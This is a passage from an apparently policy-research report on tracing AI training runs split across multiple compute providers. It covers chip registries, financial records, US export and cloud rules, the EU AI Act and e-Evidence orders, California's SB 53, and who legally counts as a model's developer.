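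A chip registry would be useful even without access to the chips. Owners would have to report when they acquired, transferred or scrapped AI processors. Rahman considers chip tracking one of the most effective measures against hidden split runs, because splitting makes training less efficient, so it needs more hardware. The more chips an organiser needs, the harder it is to obtain them all without appearing in a registry that covers most of the supply.

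Registries could also check where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can respond to, and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. Using several servers could narrow its location further. If many chips stopped responding, that would be a reason to investigate.

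A chip registry would list a cloud provider's chips under the provider's name, so an investigator would still need the provider's customer records to identify who rented them. The registry would also miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners had to register them later.

#### Financial records

Financial records can connect customers whom the providers see as unrelated. An organiser has to pay every commercial host, and the payments may lead back to one bank account even if each cloud account is under a different name. The eight-provider run would cost tens of millions of dollars, which is hard to pay without leaving bank records. Payments through separate companies would take longer to trace, because investigators would have to find out who funded each company.

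The Shenzhen University case shows that useful financial records can be public. Procurement documents linked the university to a provider without the provider's help. They didn't show how much computation the university had done or whether it had trained a model, but they identified the company whose records might show this.

#### Insiders and inspections

Splitting a run involves more hosts but may not add many people who know much about it. An engineer at one of eight clouds knows that the cloud has a large customer, and perhaps that the customer is training something. The organiser's own engineers know what they are training and where all the parts are. A whistleblower programme is therefore likely to learn more from one of the organiser's engineers than from the staff of several clouds, although Baker and colleagues caution that its success depends on how many people know the secret and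 how loyal they are.

Inspectors could learn even more from the organiser's offices. They might find the training code, the finished weights and the invoices from every provider, which together could establish that the run took place, how large it was and who directed it. Inspectors first need to know whose offices to search, but a single provider's customer record, a bank transfer or a procurement document may be enough to identify the organiser.

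## What the law requires across borders, and whom it counts as the developer

The law determines what records the companies that hosted parts of a training run had to keep, whether an investigator in another country can obtain them, and who is legally responsible for the finished model. Most duties now in force apply to developers, who know about the whole run, and far fewer apply to compute providers, which may each know about only part of it.

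The European Union's AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider". Here that company is the developer, and "provider" on its own still means a compute provider.

### What compute providers must record

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, each company would have to verify its foreign customers' identities, ensure that its foreign resellers ran similar checks, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024, but there is no sign that it has adopted the rule. The AGORA database of AI policies still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

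The duty to identify customers comes from a January 2021 executive order. The duty to report AI training comes from an October 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The reporting duty, which is the most useful for tracing a training run, therefore has the weaker legal basis.

The identity checks would also have gaps. They would cover foreign customers, so a foreign organiser could try to rent through an American company. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of an American provider does not account for which companies have access to customer information. If a cloud provider sells capacity to a reseller, for example, only the reseller may know who uses it.

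Export controls have produced stronger duties. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the legal position of Chinese companies that used such chips in third countries as "less settled". In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to these chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

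A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

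According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep information about each foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers. Ordinary billing records tend to omit ownership. If a data centre won't answer, the supplier has to resolve the doubt before shipping. But the checks cover only links to the listed countries, so an organiser from Brazil or Canada would pass them, and the data centre would have no reason under this rule to record how much training that customer did.

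The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control remote access. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled technology, as it does for physical exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

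Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, from the news agency IANS (2026). This could help a provider that already suspects something, but when a training run is split across providers, each may see only an ordinary customer.

### What developers must document

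Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the amount of computation used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy use. It doesn't expressly require the names of the companies that hosted the machines, so a developer could accurately document a training run split across several providers without naming any of them.

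The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. They set two levels of computation:

- Above 10²³ FLOP, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text.
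- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this level or learning that the model will reach it.

The Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins, so a developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, and the developer must record the method and assumptions behind it.

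Developers needn't prepare the technical documentation for a model if they release it under a free and open-source licence, publish its weights and don't charge for it, unless it poses systemic risk. Many of the best-known split runs could therefore be exempt. INTELLECT-1, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, is below the lower threshold anyway. Covenant-72B is above it, but Covenant AI could claim the exemption if the release met the Commission's conditions.

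The guidelines are fairly clear that all the computation in a split run counts towards the model's total. When a developer creates a model by combining sets of weights, for instance by averaging them, the computation used to produce every set is included. The Commission may have had merges of finished models in mind, but the wording also describes a DiLoCo synchronisation. Eight replicas that each take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore count as one model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

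Rejected updates are harder to classify because they could fit either of two descriptions in the guidelines. The guidelines count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of the data, but exclude failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. In Covenant-72B, counting the updates that the organiser rejected would have raised the total by about 44%, more than the 30% margin. For a run near 10²⁵ FLOP, counting or excluding rejected updates could determine whether the developer has to notify the Commission.

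Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, order changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act directs requests for information to the model's developer, and its rules on general-purpose models don't require a compute provider to record or report a customer's training.

California also regulates the developer. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Developers must report safety incidents, and large developers must also publish safety frameworks.

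SB 53 is much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough capacity to train a model that the bill covered.

### When every provider is below the threshold

A developer can't avoid the European or Californian thresholds by using more hosts, because both laws count the computation for the whole model. Rules that apply to hosts are easier to avoid this way.

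| Rule | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Effect of splitting a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic-risk duties | None on the duty |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | None on the duty |
| US export rule of 2026 | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | Access to the equivalent of about 750 H100s for companies from listed countries | Each site may be below the limit, unless linked sites count together |
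| US cloud proposal of 2024, not in force | American cloud companies; resellers indirectly | A foreign customer for identity checks; large AI training for reports | Identity checks still apply; reports might not |

Splitting a run makes it harder to catch a developer who reports a false total or nothing at all. If one company hosted the whole 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, its bills alone could disprove a developer's claim to have stayed below the European threshold. If eight companies hosted equal shares, each one's bills would cover only a quarter of the threshold, so no single company's bills would disprove the claim.

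The export rule is the only one of the four that covers sites working together. It adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. If a Chinese company organised the eight-provider run, each host would supply about 1,500 H100s, twice the limit, and would need a licence regardless of the other hosts. If the company used 17 equal hosts instead, each would supply about 700 and be below the limit. But replicas of a single model arguably share a workload, so the 17 sites might be counted together, and then all of them would need licences.

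In practice, the hosts might not know that they were linked. The licence requirement for suppliers depends on knowledge, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that this includes awareness of a high probability. A host that has never heard of the other 16 may not have that awareness, and its chip supplier would be even less likely to have it. So the rule covers split runs, but enforcing it could require the same sharing of records that providers have been reluctant to start.

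The limit also applies to capacity at any one time, not to total computation. By Heim and colleagues' estimate of H100 performance, 750 H100s would need about two years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP, but about five weeks to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B. The rule therefore makes it hard for a company from a listed country to train a leading model at one site without a licence, but the company could still do a smaller run.

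### Getting records from another country

Mutual legal assistance is the traditional way to obtain evidence from abroad. An investigator sends a request to a central authority at home, which forwards it to its foreign counterpart. The counterpart checks the request against the treaty and its own law, gets a court order if it needs one, collects the data from the provider and sends it back. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The figure is old, but many detailed logs are kept for less than half that time.

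Investigators therefore try to have the data preserved before they make the full request. Countries that belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to quickly preserve stored data for at least 60 days.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 provides two faster routes. American authorities can order a cloud provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries so that their authorities can send orders about serious crimes directly to American providers. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but had not concluded it by 2025. Neither route helps with a foreign host with no connection to the United States.

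Within the EU, the e-Evidence Regulation has made requests much faster, at least on paper. Since 18 August 2026, prosecutors and judges in one member state have been able to send orders to a provider's representative in another. McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* describes two kinds:

- A production order requires the provider to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.
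- A preservation order requires it to keep data for up to 60 days, with a possible extension of 30 days.

Every member state except Denmark takes part. The system can also reach American companies. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that a companion directive requires providers that offer services in the EU to designate an establishment or legal representative there to receive orders. According to HaystackID, a legal-technology company, a provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

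Authorities can request customer details, internet addresses, traffic data and content, according to Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation*. Customer details include billing and payment details, so authorities can request the records most likely to identify an organiser or show how many processor-hours it used. For content and most traffic data, the investigation must normally concern a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

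The Regulation also covers only data the provider already has when the order arrives, as Bird & Bird emphasise, so a prosecutor can't use an order to make a host start measuring a suspicious job. The Regulation may not apply to every host of a split run, either. *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*, an article on the news site it-daily, says the Regulation covers cloud and hosting companies, but the legal definition requires data storage to be a defining part of the service. A company that rents out bare GPUs could argue that storage is only incidental to what it sells.

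Many countries weren't ready when the Regulation began to apply. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other member states. Conventus Law reports that some countries had not yet passed the necessary laws or designated the responsible authorities, so the ten-day deadline may be optimistic for now.

A more basic limit is that the orders are available only in connection with criminal proceedings, as Reed Smith explains. A developer that fails to notify the Commission about a large run may be fined, but under the AI Act this is a regulatory breach rather than a crime. The AI Office can ask a known developer for information but can't use e-Evidence orders to find an unknown one, so it may depend on a prosecutor who is already investigating a crime such as fraud or a breach of sanctions.

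### One run in three countries

Suppose an unknown organiser trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. An American cloud provider hosts 45% of the run and a French company hosts 30%. The other 25% takes place in a country that has no legal assistance agreement with Germany, the United States or the EU. On the day the run ends, the French company discovers that its customer used forged documents from a German business. A German prosecutor opens a fraud investigation.

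On day 0, the prosecutor sends the French host a preservation order and a production order. The host keeps network logs for 30 days and invoices for several years. Within ten days, it supplies the name on the account, the payment details, and invoices for enough processor-hours to perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With a judge's approval, the prosecutor also gets the network logs. The name is false, but the logs contain the addresses of machines at two other companies that regularly exchanged data with the French site.

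On day 10, the prosecutor sends similar orders to the American cloud's representative in Ireland. US law generally lets the company give customer and billing records to a foreign authority, but not the contents of a customer's files. By day 20, the prosecutor has the name of a second company and bills for enough processor-hours to perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If this cloud also keeps network logs for 30 days, the logs it preserved on day 10 cover only the last 20 days of the run. To get the training code or saved weights, the prosecutor has to ask the American authorities for legal assistance, which may take months.

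On day 10, the prosecutor turns to the third host, whose country has no agreement with the prosecutor's. The prosecutor can send a request through diplomatic channels and offer to help in return later, but the other country doesn't have to reply. The prosecutor could also ask the host directly, but the host may refuse, or its country's law may forbid it to answer. Meanwhile, the host's logs continue to expire. The prosecutor will probably have no record of the remaining 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP or of the name the organiser used with this host.

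The bills from France and the United States add up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the jobs used nearly all the billed processor time, and investigators can tell from the network logs that they were parts of one run, this establishes that the model crossed the European threshold. But the organiser could have prevented this by placing 55% of the run in the third country. The other two hosts would then have records of only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The number of countries therefore matters less than how much of the run took place where investigators can't get the records.

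An American prosecutor would face different obstacles:

| Host | German prosecutor | American prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud | E-Evidence order for customer and billing records; legal assistance for files | Domestic subpoena or warrant, even for data stored abroad |
| French company | E-Evidence order | Legal assistance from France, unless the company is also under US jurisdiction |
| Company in the third country | Diplomatic request | Diplomatic request, or an order to an American parent company that controls the records |

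The third company's chip supplier should also have records of the host's customer checks if the host bought American chips after the new export rule took effect. The records might show whether the host looked into who owned its customers, but not how much training any of them did.

A current investigation into chip exports suggests how long such work takes. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American authorities suspect it of diverting chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and requested records from Nvidia in May 2025. American agents and Singapore police also inspected sites together, but the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Inspectors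 in such a case can at least count the chips, but most detailed logs of a training run would expire long before an investigation of this length ended.

### Who counts as the developer

Under the AI Act, the developer is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or paid. SB 53, the California law, covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a sufficiently large model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That person must also have used, or intended to use, enough computing power to reach the law's threshold.

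Neither definition mentions who owns the machines, so supplying computing power is legally separate from directing a run, which the organiser does. Pluralis would still have been the developer of Pluralis-8B if volunteers had supplied every machine.

#### An organiser who owns no machines

An organiser that rents everything is the developer under both laws if it trains the model for itself, releases it in Europe and exceeds the relevant thresholds. The location of the machines doesn't matter. The AI Act also applies to developers outside the EU and normally requires them to appoint a representative there. Developers of qualifying open models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

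The laws differ on who counts as the developer when the organiser works for a client. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer is the company that has the model developed on its behalf and places it on the market, even though another company trained it. Under California's definition, the company that did the work "trained" the model and the client may have "initiated" the training, so the law could cover both.

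The two laws also differ on models that are never released. The AI Act's duties depend on placing the model on the European market. The guidelines count some internal uses as doing so, such as processes essential to a service for others, but the Act might not cover a model trained and used entirely outside Europe. SB 53's definition of a developer doesn't depend on release, so an organiser can come under it during training. This makes California's definition a better fit for tracing secret runs, although its compute threshold is ten times higher.

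#### A volunteer who supplies 5%

In the run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a volunteer who supplies 5% of the computation performs 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times the European level for a general-purpose model, but this contribution alone doesn't make the volunteer the developer. Under the guidelines, if different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium places it on the market, the consortium's coordinator is usually the developer. The consortium itself might be the developer, and the Commission will decide case by case.

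California's law could leave a little more doubt about whether a volunteer counts as a developer, because the volunteer's machine does train part of the model. But the requirement to use or intend to use enough computing power should exclude someone who contributes 5% of it and has no say in the rest. The answer could change if the volunteer also helped plan the run or recruit other contributors.

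A volunteer can still become a developer after the run. Participants in Covenant-72B calculated the full new weights on their own machines. If a participant in a similar run were the first to publish the model in Europe, under their own name, the Commission would have to decide whether that person had "developed" it or only distributed someone else's work. The participant could also continue training the model alone. The guidelines normally treat someone who modifies another developer's model as the developer of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

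This one-third rule may leave a gap when a model passes from one independent company to another. Suppose the first company trains it with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the second adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.19 × 10²⁵, exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added slightly less than a third of the original compute. If the second company knows how much compute the first used, the one-third test doesn't make it the developer.

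The Commission could close the gap in several ways. If the second company was really working for the first, all the computation counts toward the first company's model. If the second company couldn't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the guidelines substitute a much lower limit of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which its own training would easily exceed. The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission can look at whether the extra training significantly changed what the model can do. It can also designate the model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

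#### A reseller

A reseller is not the developer under the AI Act or SB 53, even if it supplied all the computing power for the run, because it neither decides what to train nor places the model on the market. Neither law therefore requires it to record the run, although it may be the only company that has both the organiser's name and the total number of processor-hours.

American law focuses more on resellers. The 2024 proposal would have required US cloud providers to ensure that their foreign resellers identified customers. The new export rule also covers access through an intermediary, so a data centre operator can't comply just by checking that a reseller has no links to China. It may also need to find out who the reseller's customers are. Neither measure would make the reseller responsible for the model.

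#### A network governed by token holders

A blockchain network may let its token holders vote on the software, the budget or the next model. Holding tokens doesn't make someone a developer, just as a small shareholder isn't the developer of a company's products. If a company or foundation writes the training code, manages the run and publishes the model, it is probably the coordinator in the Commission's sense, even if token holders approved the plan. Covenant AI fits this description better than the people who ran the Bittensor network.

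It would be harder to name a developer if no company acted as one. The AI Act's definition includes any "other body", so the network as a whole might qualify. California's definition covers whoever initiated the training, which could mean the person who proposed the run, the few token holders with enough votes to approve it, or the person who started the program. Someone with a majority of the tokens may well direct the run, while thousands of other holders never vote.

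Courts have sometimes treated such networks as legal bodies. In 2023, a federal court in California accepted that Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders, was an unincorporated association that the commodities regulator could sue. But this was a default judgment, entered after nobody appeared to defend the network, so it is a weak precedent. Even then, a regulator that fines a network still needs to find somebody who can pay, produce the training records or withdraw the model. Withdrawal may be impossible once people have copied the weights.
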